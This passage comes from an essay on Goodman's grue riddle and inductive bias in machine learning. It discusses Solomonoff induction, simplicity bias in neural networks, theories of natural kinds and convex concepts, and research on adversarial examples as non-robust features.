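*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c* for every *x*.

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. If *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, the two complexities differ by at most *c* bits, and *c* is the same for all *x*, a result called the invariance theorem. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only results that hold for every choice.

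### How large the constant can be

The theorem puts no limit on the size of *c*. For any rival hypothesis, however contrived, we can build a machine *V* that outputs the rival's predictions if the first bit of its input is 1, and runs the rest of the input as a program for *U* if the first bit is 0. *V* is universal because it can do everything *U* can, and the rival's program on it is one bit long. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the interpreter that translates from *V* to *U* has to contain the whole rival.

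*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a "gruesome" machine on which a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of only zeros.

For a small dataset, the constant can be larger than the descriptions being compared. Each of the 256 oatmeal functions is a list of eight answers, so eight bits are enough to write down any of them, but even a very compact interpreter usually takes hundreds of bits. The theorem therefore allows two languages to rank the 256 functions in opposite orders.

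Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that different languages lead to the same predictions, given enough data. Suppose the true rule has a program of *K* bits, so its starting probability is at least 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the learner gives the correct next observation a probability below one half, that observation eliminates programs that held more than half of the remaining total probability. This can happen at most *K* times, because the true rule is never eliminated and the total therefore cannot fall below 2⁻ᴷ. A learner who uses another language makes at most *K* + *c* such mistakes.

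But a learner whose language favours grue will predict that the first emerald examined after *t* is blue, and will correct itself only after seeing that the emerald is green. Goodman wanted a reason to avoid that mistake, but the convergence theorem allows it as one of the *c* permitted mistakes. A network cannot make even this correction once its training has ended.

There is no neutral choice of machine either. Müller notes that one cannot single out a correct *U*, or average over all of them, and connects this with Goodman's riddle. His theory keeps only the predictions on which all universal machines agree. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rewrites Solomonoff's method as ordinary Bayesian learning and finds that it gives no justification for preferring simple hypotheses. The method instead assumes that the process behind the data is "effective", roughly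 meaning that a computer could calculate its probabilities. The hypotheses "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" satisfy that assumption equally well. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also rejects the idea that Solomonoff's prior or any other is universal.

### Switches at a late, complex time

The theorem does rule out some grue-like hypotheses. Let grue-*N* be the hypothesis that emeralds are green up to the *N*th one examined and blue after that. Its description has to specify *N*. Suppose that on machine *U* its shortest description is *d* bits longer than that of the green hypothesis. Switching to machine *V* can shorten the description of grue-*N* by at most *c* bits and lengthen that of green by at most *c* bits. So if *d* is more than 2*c*, green is simpler on both machines.

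No language can make all the switches simple, either. There are only 1,023 programs of fewer than 10 bits, so in any language at most 1,023 values of *N* have such short descriptions. A speaker with a basic word for "green until 2030 and blue afterwards" still has to spell out the date for most other years. Müller calculates that, as a result, after a long run of *n* ones, Solomonoff's method gives a probability of the order of 1/*n* that the next digit is a zero, for most values of *n*.

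Müller uses this to answer Goodman. If *N* is very large and has no short description, the regularity without the switch is simpler, and the observer should bet on it. This is correct for such an *N*, but Goodman's *t* need not be that large or that hard to describe. If *c* is 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees agreement only about switches that take more than 2,000 extra bits to describe, such as one at a patternless number of over 600 digits. Specifying any second since the big bang takes only 59 bits.

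The invariance theorem therefore helps rule out *f*′, the function that reverses a trained model's answers outside the training set. A program for *f*′ normally has to list the training inputs, and that list is very long in any language that does not already include the dataset. But the theorem does not help rule out "the corner pixel is yellow" or "the animal is on grass", since these rules take few extra bits to write.

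### Aaronson on grue as a small effect

Fifteen years before the cat-and-dog example, Aaronson approached the riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) by asking how description length grows with the size of a problem.

Aaronson imagines a programming language that lacks multiplication and provides only the function *F*(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. A sensible programmer would define multiplication once and then forget about *F*. One definition that works is

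*xy* = (*F*(2*x*, *x* + *y*) − 33*x* + *y*)/4.

This line adds the same number of symbols to a program of ten lines as to one of a million. Likewise, a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and use it from then on. In a language that does not allow definitions, every mention of green needs the long phrase, and descriptions might become ten times as long. With or without definitions, a description length that grew polynomially with the size of the problem does not start to grow exponentially.

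The exception is a language with less expressive power. Aaronson's example is a person who has never heard of differential equations and has to use Newton's mechanics through a huge table of precomputed solutions. Newton's theory would look as unwieldy to that person as Ptolemy's epicycles, because the person's language can express less. "Green" and "grue" speakers, by contrast, can express all the same things.

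A theorem that Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 shows what the extra length costs a learner. Let *H* be a finite class of hypotheses that contains the true one, and suppose the training examples and later cases come independently from one distribution. With

*m* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in *H* that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. If each hypothesis has a description of 100 bits, *H* has at most 2¹⁰⁰ members, and for ε = δ = 1% the learner needs about 7,400 examples. Fifty extra bits for definitions raise this to about 10,900, an increase of nearly half. For hypotheses of 100,000 bits, the same fifty bits raise the requirement by 0.05%. Aaronson accordingly calls grue a "small-*n* effect", which matters less and less as learning problems get more complicated.

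Aaronson doesn't claim that this solves the riddle, and accepts that vocabulary could matter for a prediction about emeralds. As *n* grows, a grue speaker needs fewer extra examples, but the disagreement about emeralds examined after *t* does not shrink. Valiant's guarantee, like the one for empirical risk minimisation, is the same for any class of a given size, so it also covers the 2¹⁰⁰ shortest hypotheses in the grue language. It holds only for the training distribution. Aaronson considers this limit the theory's most serious drawback and compares it to a student cramming for an exam by solving last year's problems.

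### What networks compute before training

Whatever the right language may be, networks are strongly biased towards functions that people would call simple. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this bias in untrained networks. The main network had seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

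If all the functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the *r*th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7*r*), which is about 1 in 89 for the most common. If this formula also holds for the functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions had low complexity.

A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to make a difference, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If random weights produce each function with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions have similar total probabilities. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together be about a million times as likely as those with a complexity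 of 20 bits.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that ordinary networks of this kind are close to the point where the effects cancel. To see whether generalisation depended on the preference, they weakened it by widening the spread of initial weights in networks whose units have a smooth, S-shaped response, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

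On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse. They still favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵, but not by enough to offset the number of complex ones. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance, as expected from Wolpert's theorem. The same weakening also made networks worse at classifying handwritten digits and small photographs.

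Training produced functions of each complexity about as often as one would predict from random weights and the fit to the data alone. This suggests that much of the inductive bias comes from how weights map to functions rather than from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues expect the training algorithm to contribute more in large modern models.

However, their test inputs came from the same set of 128 as the training inputs, so the results concern ordinary generalisation. The networks with the stronger preference also usually learned functions simpler than the target, so the preferred function need not be the true one.

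### The language of a network

Both teams mostly measured simplicity with a Lempel–Ziv method, related to the ones that compress computer files. It reads the 128 answers as one string and gives a low complexity score to strings that repeat earlier patterns. The string depends on the order of the input combinations. In the usual order, which counts upwards in binary, "the first input is on" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. In a scrambled order, this function becomes a string with no visible pattern, and some other function that had no visible pattern in the usual order becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones.

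Specifying an arbitrary order takes about 716 bits, more than five times the length of any of the functions, so the invariance theorem allows this reversal too.

Mingard and colleagues say that there is nothing fundamental about this measure, and for images they use another, which estimates how densely the boundaries between labels are packed. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input. The measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they detected, and the paper leaves open which best captures regularities in the real world.

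Each function's probability is how often a network computes it when the weights are set at random, so the probabilities do not depend on any of these measures. Solomonoff's probabilities similarly come from running random programs on *U*. In effect, the network is the reference machine and its weights are the program, though a network of fixed size is not universal. A function that random weights often produce is simple in the network's own language.

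That language still depends on how someone encodes the inputs. Suppose a network receives *g* (green or blue) and *s* (examined before *t* or not). The function "copy the first input" then labels a stone green exactly when *g* is 1. If the network instead receives *u* (grue or bleen) and *s*, the same function has the same probability as before, but it now tracks grue, and tracking green requires the exclusive-or of both inputs. The developer who chooses the inputs therefore chooses the basic predicates, and that choice can affect the network's predictions, just as the choice between feet and yards changed a linear model's prediction.

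The network's design also matters, and networks do not all share a single order of simplicity. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* trained networks on data that fitted both a rule based on counting and one based on hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed.

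### Two multiplication tables

One experiment tested whether simplicity could predict which of two exact rules a network would learn from ambiguous training data. The rules came from group theory. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, subject to a few laws, and its multiplication table lists all the results. The researchers took pairs of groups of equal size, gave their elements the same labels, and trained small one-hidden-layer networks only on the entries where the two tables agreed.

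The group S5 consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its operation is to do one rearrangement after another. A5 contains the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. The group A5×Z2 also has 120 elements, each made of a member *h* of A5 and a bit *k*. Its operation is

(*h*₁, *k*₁)(*h*₂, *k*₂) = (*h*₁*h*₂, *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂).

If we write the elements of S5 in the same form, the operation is identical when *k*₁ is 0, but when *k*₁ is 1 it first replaces *h*₂ with a relabelled version of itself. The value of *k*₁ resembles the date in the definition of grue. The tables agree on 55% of all entries: the half where *k*₁ is 0, and the tenth of the other half where the relabelling changes nothing.

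| First group | Second group | Shared entries | Learned the first | Learned the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | A5×Z2 | 55% | about 4% of 100 runs | about 6% |
| S4 | A4×Z2 | 58% | 6.5% of 10,000 runs | 0.5% |
| Z48×Z2 | A non-commutative variant | 75% | Some runs | None |
| Z100 | Z50×Z2 | 51% | None | None |

In the first pair, about 90% of the networks learned neither table, 4% learned one and 6% learned the other. That difference is only about two networks, too small to show whether they learn one group more readily. In the second pair, built in the same way from rearrangements of four objects, 93% learned neither, but the rest learned S4 thirteen times as often as the other group. In the third pair, the networks learned only the commutative group, where the order of the elements makes no difference. The failure on the last pair may have a separate cause, since some answers were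 more common in the shared entries than in the full tables.

Held-out testing would have missed all of this. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the entries shared by S5 and A5×Z2, the networks always got the remaining shared entries right. On the entries where the two groups differ, most of the networks still matched neither group.

To explain the choice between S4 and A4×Z2, the researchers compared three properties of the trained networks, including the final training loss (the error score that training reduces) and the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The weight norm is low when a network can produce confident answers with small weights, so it indicates how efficiently the network does the calculation.

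The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a setting inside it takes about λ more bits. A low λ indicates a simple solution in much the same sense as Hubinger's count of programs, since many settings implement nearly the same function.

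All three properties tended to be lower in the networks that learned S4. Those that learned A4×Z2 had higher coefficients and losses, but still lower than those of a typical network that learned neither. The prediction was far from exact, because many networks that learned neither table also had a low coefficient and a low loss. These networks may have found other simple rules that nobody has identified. The loss and the coefficient were also so strongly correlated that the experiment could not show which mattered.

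These are all properties of a network after training. Predicting its choice beforehand would require a measure of the groups themselves, and the researchers did not find one that worked. They tried a formula that takes the dimensions of a group's irreducible representations (the basic ways of representing it by matrices), raises each to some power *p* greater than 2, and adds the results. A lower total should mean a simpler group. The dimensions are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for S4, and six 1s and two 3s for A4×Z2, so the total for S4 is higher by 2ᵖ − 4, which is positive for every *p* above 2. The formula therefore always predicts A4×Z2, which the networks learned less often.

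Training on the shared entries also did not reliably keep a network on a rule it had already learned. The researchers taught networks the S5 table from a random sample of all its entries, then continued training on the shared entries alone. In 7% of cases, the network lost part of the S5 table while still getting every shared entry right. The figure was 8% for networks first taught A5×Z2.

### Truth and compression

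A language model learns to predict text, and a good predictor of a text can also compress it. If a model trained on contradictory documents favours the rules that compress them best, it should lean towards the truth when the errors are unrelated, because one true rule covers many cases while each error has to be memorised separately. That preference should disappear when the errors follow a false rule as consistent as the true one, since both rules would be equally easy to compress.

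In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with language models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random for some models and followed one false rule for each type of problem for others.

The usual test checks whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This test is biased when wrong answers vary. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data might give 50% to the correct answer and spread the other 50% over 12 possible errors, about 4% each. The correct answer would then win every comparison, even though the model doesn't favour the truth. Krestnikov therefore added the probabilities of all the possible errors to that of the correct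 answer and calculated the correct answer's share of the total, which is 50% for a model with no preference.

With random errors, correct answers had a share of 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights and below 50% in the smaller models. The usual test gave 87.4% for the 86-million-weight model. With a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and close to 50% after a correction for answer length. The pattern was similar in models with up to 3 billion weights. A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs that consistently replaced names with others, such as "France" with "Japan", showed no preference for the true version.

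Compression would predict this contrast, but further tests counted against that explanation. Krestnikov gave models false multiplication rules that added an offset from a table of 1 to 64 entries. A longer table makes a longer rule, so under the compression explanation the share of correct answers should have risen with table size. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for tables with 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries. Krestnikov withdraws the earlier conclusion that compression explains the preference. The 55.6% result is also puzzling, because a table with one entry is a single consistent rule, yet the models still slightly favoured the truth.

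The share did depend on whether a model could predict which error would appear. For models with 474 million weights, it was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when a single visible digit determined which error the text contained. The lower figure may partly reflect less confidence in the correct answer, which still had a higher probability than the specific error in the text.

At least in these small models, training gave little or no advantage to a true rule over an equally regular false one. This result bears on Goodman's riddle because "grue" also follows a consistent rule. Unlike Goodman's observations of emeralds, though, these training data contain contradictions, so no rule fits all of them.

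### Whether simplicity is a reason for trust

Simplicity bias explains why networks avoid functions like *f*′, and why a network trained on half of the inputs can get the other half right. It explains much less about which of several simple rules a network will adopt, as the multiplication tables show.

To justify trusting a network's predictions, we would also need to know that the world's rules are short in the network's language. Mingard and colleagues think networks succeed across many sciences because their biases reflect something deep about the structure of nature. Aaronson takes a similar view of vocabulary, holding that green goes "with the grain" of the world and grue against it, and that why this is so is a question about the world rather than about language. Both may well be right, but the evidence for a match between language and world comes from cases people have already checked,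 and grue fits those cases too.

For some problems, simplicity is a warning sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a task which took evolution millions of years and has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very small network seems to solve it, the network has probably found a shortcut. The paper uses such small networks to detect shortcuts in a dataset before training a larger network.

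This advice is the opposite of Occam's razor, and it suits photographs of cows better than the razor does. Mineralogists know enough about emeralds to expect a simple rule for their colour, while anyone who has tried to program a computer to recognise animals knows enough to expect a complicated rule for identifying cows.

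## Similarity and natural kinds

Grue emeralds would not all look alike, because some would be green and others blue. Green emeralds do look alike, so perhaps green is projectible because green things really are similar. If so, the privileged vocabulary required to measure simplicity could be the one whose words group things that resemble each other. Philosophers call such a group a natural kind if its members belong together in nature and not just because someone chose to group them. Gold is a standard example.

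A grue speaker can reply that grue things are alike too, since they are all grue. Defenders of similarity therefore have to explain what makes one resemblance more genuine than another. W. V. Quine based his answer on human psychology, and David Lewis based his on the structure of the world.

### Quine's innate sense of similarity

In the 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine explained the difference between green and grue by similarity. Any two green emeralds look alike, whereas a pair of grue emeralds could consist of a green stone and a blue one, which are less alike.

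1. Nobody can learn from examples without already treating some things as more alike than others. An animal that gets a reward for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If it found everything equally similar, the reward would teach it nothing about new shapes.
2. Learning depends on such a standard, so at least part of the standard must be innate.
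3. Animals whose innate standards led them to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce.
4. People have therefore inherited a standard that fits nature's groupings fairly well, and by that standard green things are alike and grue things are not.

Quine knew that the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but he didn't think this circularity mattered, because he saw philosophy as part of science and therefore free to use its results.

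The main objection is to the fourth step. Natural selection can only act on predictions that animals have already made. Suppose *t* is the start of 2030. Ancestors who projected grue would have made the same predictions as our actual ancestors in every generation so far, and left just as many descendants. Our survival is therefore no evidence that we should project green.

Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, discusses the further difficulty that bad reasoning can help an animal survive. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does a hiker little harm, but the reverse mistake may be fatal, so evolution may have made people too ready to see living things. One reply is that science corrects such errors, as when biologists classed dolphins with mammals despite their resemblance to fish. But Scholz points out that this reply relies on the success of science rather than on our innate sense of similarity.

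### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis set out a theory of natural properties in the 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals" and developed it in later work. The theory can be applied to Goodman's riddle.

1. Every collection of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. Grue is therefore a property, and so are countless others that nobody has named.
2. A small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Mass and electric charge are likely examples. Things that share such a property resemble each other whatever anyone thinks about them.
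3. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply one can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Colours are much less natural than mass, and grue is less natural than the colours.
4. A reasonable person starts with a bias towards hypotheses about more natural properties, and so expects green emeralds.

Lewis can accept Goodman's symmetry argument and still say that only one of the two vocabularies matches the world. The perfectly natural properties would also provide a reference language for measuring description length.

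The main objection is that we have no independent way to find out which properties are natural. Grue speakers could write a physics in their own terms, call its basic properties natural and cite all the same observations. Scorzato makes a related complaint about quarks, the particles that make up protons. It is hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that our best theories use it. But if that is the reason, we cannot use naturalness to choose between theories.

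Scholz defends a view close to Lewis's by arguing that polio vaccines and rockets to Mars would be hard to explain unless scientific concepts captured some of nature's structure. That seems reasonable, but all these successes came before *t* and would also have occurred in a world whose structure was grue-like with a later cutoff. The argument therefore works only if we already consider such worlds unlikely.

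### The ugly duckling theorem

We could try to avoid both psychology and metaphysics by measuring the similarity of two things by the number of properties they share. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved in the 1960s that any two things share the same number of properties if all properties count equally. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes a duckling and a swan just as similar as two swans.

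Suppose there are three stones. Stone A is green, and someone examined it before *t*. Stone B is green, stone C is blue, and nobody examined either before *t*. If we count predicates that are true of the same stones as one predicate, there are 2³ = 8 predicates, because each is either true or false of each stone.

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green and blue | no | no | no |
| Green and examined before *t* | yes | no | no |
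| Green and not examined before *t* | no | yes | no |
| Blue | no | no | yes |
| Green | yes | yes | no |
| Grue | yes | no | yes |
| Not examined before *t* | no | yes | yes |
| A stone | yes | yes | yes |

A shares two predicates with B, "green" and "a stone", and two with C, "grue" and "a stone". By this count, A is no more similar to B, the other green stone, than to C, the blue one.

The same happens with any number of distinguishable objects. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that is true of two particular objects can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so the two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, a quarter of the total. For ten objects, that is 256 out of 1,024.

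To make A and B the most similar pair, we have to give some predicates more weight than others. If "green" counts three times, A and B share four points and the other pairs share two. If "grue" counts three times instead, A and C become the most similar pair. Leaving out the predicates that seem contrived is also a form of weighting, since it gives them a weight of zero.

The lesson of the theorem is much the same as that of the uniform prior over oatmeal functions, under which no amount of tasting changed the predictions. It means that similarity cannot justify a choice of predicates unless something else justifies the weights. It doesn't refute Quine or Lewis, who both reject equal weighting.

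### Convex regions

In 1990 the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality, such as hue or brightness, and each object is a point. The closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A property is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors counts it as natural only if the region is convex, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in the region.

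The way people categorise may produce convex regions. Suppose they call a shade green if it is closer to a typical green than to a typical example of any other colour. The boundary between two colours then lies halfway between their typical examples and is flat, and a region with only such boundaries is convex. Convexity also supports generalisation, because someone who knows that two shades are green can infer that the shades between them are green too.

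Grue fails this test in a space with wavelength as one dimension and date of first examination as the other. Suppose green light has a wavelength of 500 to 560 nanometres and blue light 450 to 500. A stone of 530 nanometres first examined at the start of 2020 is grue, and so is one of 470 nanometres first examined at the start of 2032. A stone of 485 nanometres first examined at the start of 2029 lies three-quarters of the way from the first to the second. It is blue and was first examined before *t*, so it is not grue. Green passes the test because it covers the same range of wavelengths at every date.

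But a grue speaker would use different axes. In *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, Täljedal draws a full colour circle in which grue lies between "bleen" and "yellet", a colour that is yellow before the cutoff and violet after it. Every region of this circle is convex, and each colour always keeps the same neighbours. Adding time as a further dimension makes grue the straight band and green the broken one. Gärdenfors had conceded that such a space is easy to construct, but replied that legitimate spaces have natural dimensions and that grue and bleen are not natural dimensions. Täljedal answers that this judgement about dimensions, rather than convexity, then excludes grue.

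Gärdenfors saw the choice between competing spaces as a further problem. As Scholz reconstructs his position, our spaces are not arbitrary because evolution adapted them to the world. This is Quine's argument again, and it faces the same objections. Douven and Gärdenfors (2018) later proposed in *What are natural concepts?* that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. This might explain why people divide a space as they do, but a grue speaker could apply the same design principles to the relabelled space.

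The test may also exclude too much. Täljedal notes that "mortal" covers two separate blocks in a space of life and time, one for being alive earlier and one for being dead later, yet "all people are mortal" is a good generalisation. The comparison best fits the version of grue in which stones change colour, but "fragile" and "inflammable", which don't involve dates, raise the same problem.

### Scorzato's solution

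Scorzato combines Gärdenfors's convexity, applied only to direct measurements, with a measure of complexity. The complexity measure has to handle an extreme form of the language problem. Anyone can invent a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the laws of a theory hold, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. If simplicity were measured by counting hypotheses, every theory would be equally simple.

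Scorzato replies that nobody can measure Ξ directly. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a connected range of error around it, such as 20 ± 1 °C, rather than two separate ranges, such as "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C". For several quantities measured together, the range becomes a region, which Scorzato requires to be convex.

Suppose *t* is midnight, and someone first examines an emerald at about that time. The instrument reads 530 ± 5 nanometres, and the clock could be wrong by a minute either way. To translate the result into grue terms, we can define a stone's grue number as its wavelength if someone examines it before *t*, and as 1,000 minus its wavelength otherwise, so that green and blue swap at *t*. The examination could have happened on either side of midnight, so the grue number is either 530 ± 5 or 470 ± 5. A single range covering both of these separate intervals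 would run from 465 to 535, seven times as wide as the original.

Scorzato defines two formulations of a theory as equivalent only if they agree logically and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A theory's epistemic complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, which must include the quantities it treats as directly measurable. Writing a theory as Ξ = 0 normally loses precision, so the result isn't equivalent. The grue theory needs an extra step to define grue from colour and time, which makes it more complex than the green theory. Scientists can then discard any theory that is more complex than a rival and no more accurate.

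Long after *t*, nobody can tell which emeralds in a box of green ones are grue without a record of when each was first examined. Scorzato compares this problem to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters could shorten the theory by inventing a word for "people, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld". But using that word throughout science would require every survey to ask whether the respondent had lived there.

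The geometry alone doesn't escape Goodman's symmetry. If an instrument measured grue numbers directly and read 530 ± 5 at midnight, the *wavelength* would be either 530 ± 5 or 470 ± 5, and green would have the split region. The asymmetry arises because real instruments respond to wavelength. A light meter and a clock sealed in a box could display grue numbers, but an error in the clock could still switch the display from 530 to 470.

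The asymmetry between green and grue is real, but it comes from the behaviour of light and instruments, which we know about only from observations made before *t*. It therefore gives no independent reason to expect emeralds to be green afterwards. Scorzato does not claim that it does, and regards the demand for such a reason as a return to Hume's problem. Scorzato aims for a general rule that matches the choices scientists agree on, and knows of no counterexample. This achieves much of what Goodman wanted, but does not give users of a trained model the assurance they would like.

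The solution is also less helpful for photographs than for emeralds. A camera directly measures pixel brightness, and both "cow" and "on grass" have to be computed from it. If the two rules fit the photographs equally well, Scorzato's criterion favours the less complex one, which could easily be the grass rule.

### Similarity inside a network

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a representation. The list gives the input a position in a space, and later layers tend to respond similarly to nearby inputs. A trained network thus has its own similarity space, and researchers can test whether its classes are convex in that space.

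Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, did this for networks that handle photographs, wrist-movement data, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. They used two scores:

- **Euclidean convexity.** Take two inputs that the network puts in the same class and choose ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their representations. Feed these points through the remaining layers. The score is the share that the network puts in the same class.
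- **Graph convexity.** Link each representation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of the intermediate points on the path that belong to the class.

The second score allows for curved spaces, where a straight line may pass through areas with no real data. In all five domains, both scores were well above what random labels would give, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For the wrist-movement network, Euclidean convexity rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last.

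The network's design guarantees the 100%. The final step computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers and picks the class with the highest score. If "cat" scores higher than "dog" at two points, it also scores higher everywhere on the line between them, because both scores change at a constant rate along the line. The design doesn't guarantee this for the earlier layers, so the results there are more informative. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as saying that convexity might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn.

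Tětková and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned networks are better at recognising classes that were more convex before fine-tuning. The correlation between convexity and the share of a class's examples that the network recognised was 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the graph score. They call this a strong association, but it accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the variation. The correlations also combine classes from all five domains, although the scores are not directly comparable between domains. The test examples came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, so the result concerns in-distribution accuracy and not the inputs on which rival functions disagree.

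Convexity could not single out the right rival anyway, because a network can make a grue-like class convex. Take the cat-and-dog classifier again, with *x* for the animal and *y* for the corner pixel, and suppose it has learned the unwanted rule *x* ⊕ *y*. One layer can compute

*h*₁ = *x* + *y* and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1),

and the next can compute *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

| Photograph | *x* | *y* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
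|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, red corner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat, yellow corner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, yellow corner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the original space, the point halfway between the two photographs with output 1 is also halfway between the two with output 0. That point cannot belong to both classes, so the classes cannot both be convex. In the space of *h*₁ and *h*₂, the two photographs with output 1 land on the same point, and a straight line separates them from the others, so both classes are convex. The network has relabelled the axes, as Täljedal did for grue.

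Tětková and colleagues prove that a change of axes preserves Euclidean convexity if it shifts, rotates or stretches the whole space. Their proof does not cover the switch to grue and bleen, which reverses the colours on only one side of *t*. It also does not cover what a network does between layers, where steps like the "max" above can bend the space.

A network whose similarity space resembles ours is more likely to extend a category the way people would, which is useful when the goal is to match human categories. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity in image networks correlates with agreement with human judgements of similarity. This agreement is less useful when human judgements are misleading, as they were when people classed dolphins as fish, or when a network relies on features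 that people cannot see. For example, a pneumonia network that grouped X-rays by hospital could have perfectly convex classes and still misdiagnose patients from another hospital.

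## Predictive features that people cannot see

People cannot see some of the features that image classifiers rely on, even when they know where to look. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network misclassify them, but too slightly for people to notice. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers made tiny changes to its pixels.

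Images altered to fool one network often fooled other networks too, even into giving the same wrong label. Researchers had first assumed that each alteration would fool only the network it was designed for. They had also assumed that the networks had overfitted noise in their training sets, but noise peculiar to one training set would not explain the shared errors.

### Training on invisible features

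Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial alterations change features that really predict the label. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and a feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary alters every image, within some small limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A useful, non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

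Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign correctly classifies 84% of animals. A faint pattern in the pixels averages 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign correctly classifies 99.9%. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible will rely mostly on the pattern. But subtracting 0.06 from the pattern's value in a typical cat photograph makes that value typical of a dog, and nobody looking at the photograph would see a difference.

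To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the invisible features matched the correct meaning of the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. They chose a new class for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. They altered the pixels slightly to make the network classify the photograph as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
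4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new classes at random, so a photograph's label had almost nothing to do with what a person could see in it. In the other, the new class depended on the old one. For example, every dog was labeled "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

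| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

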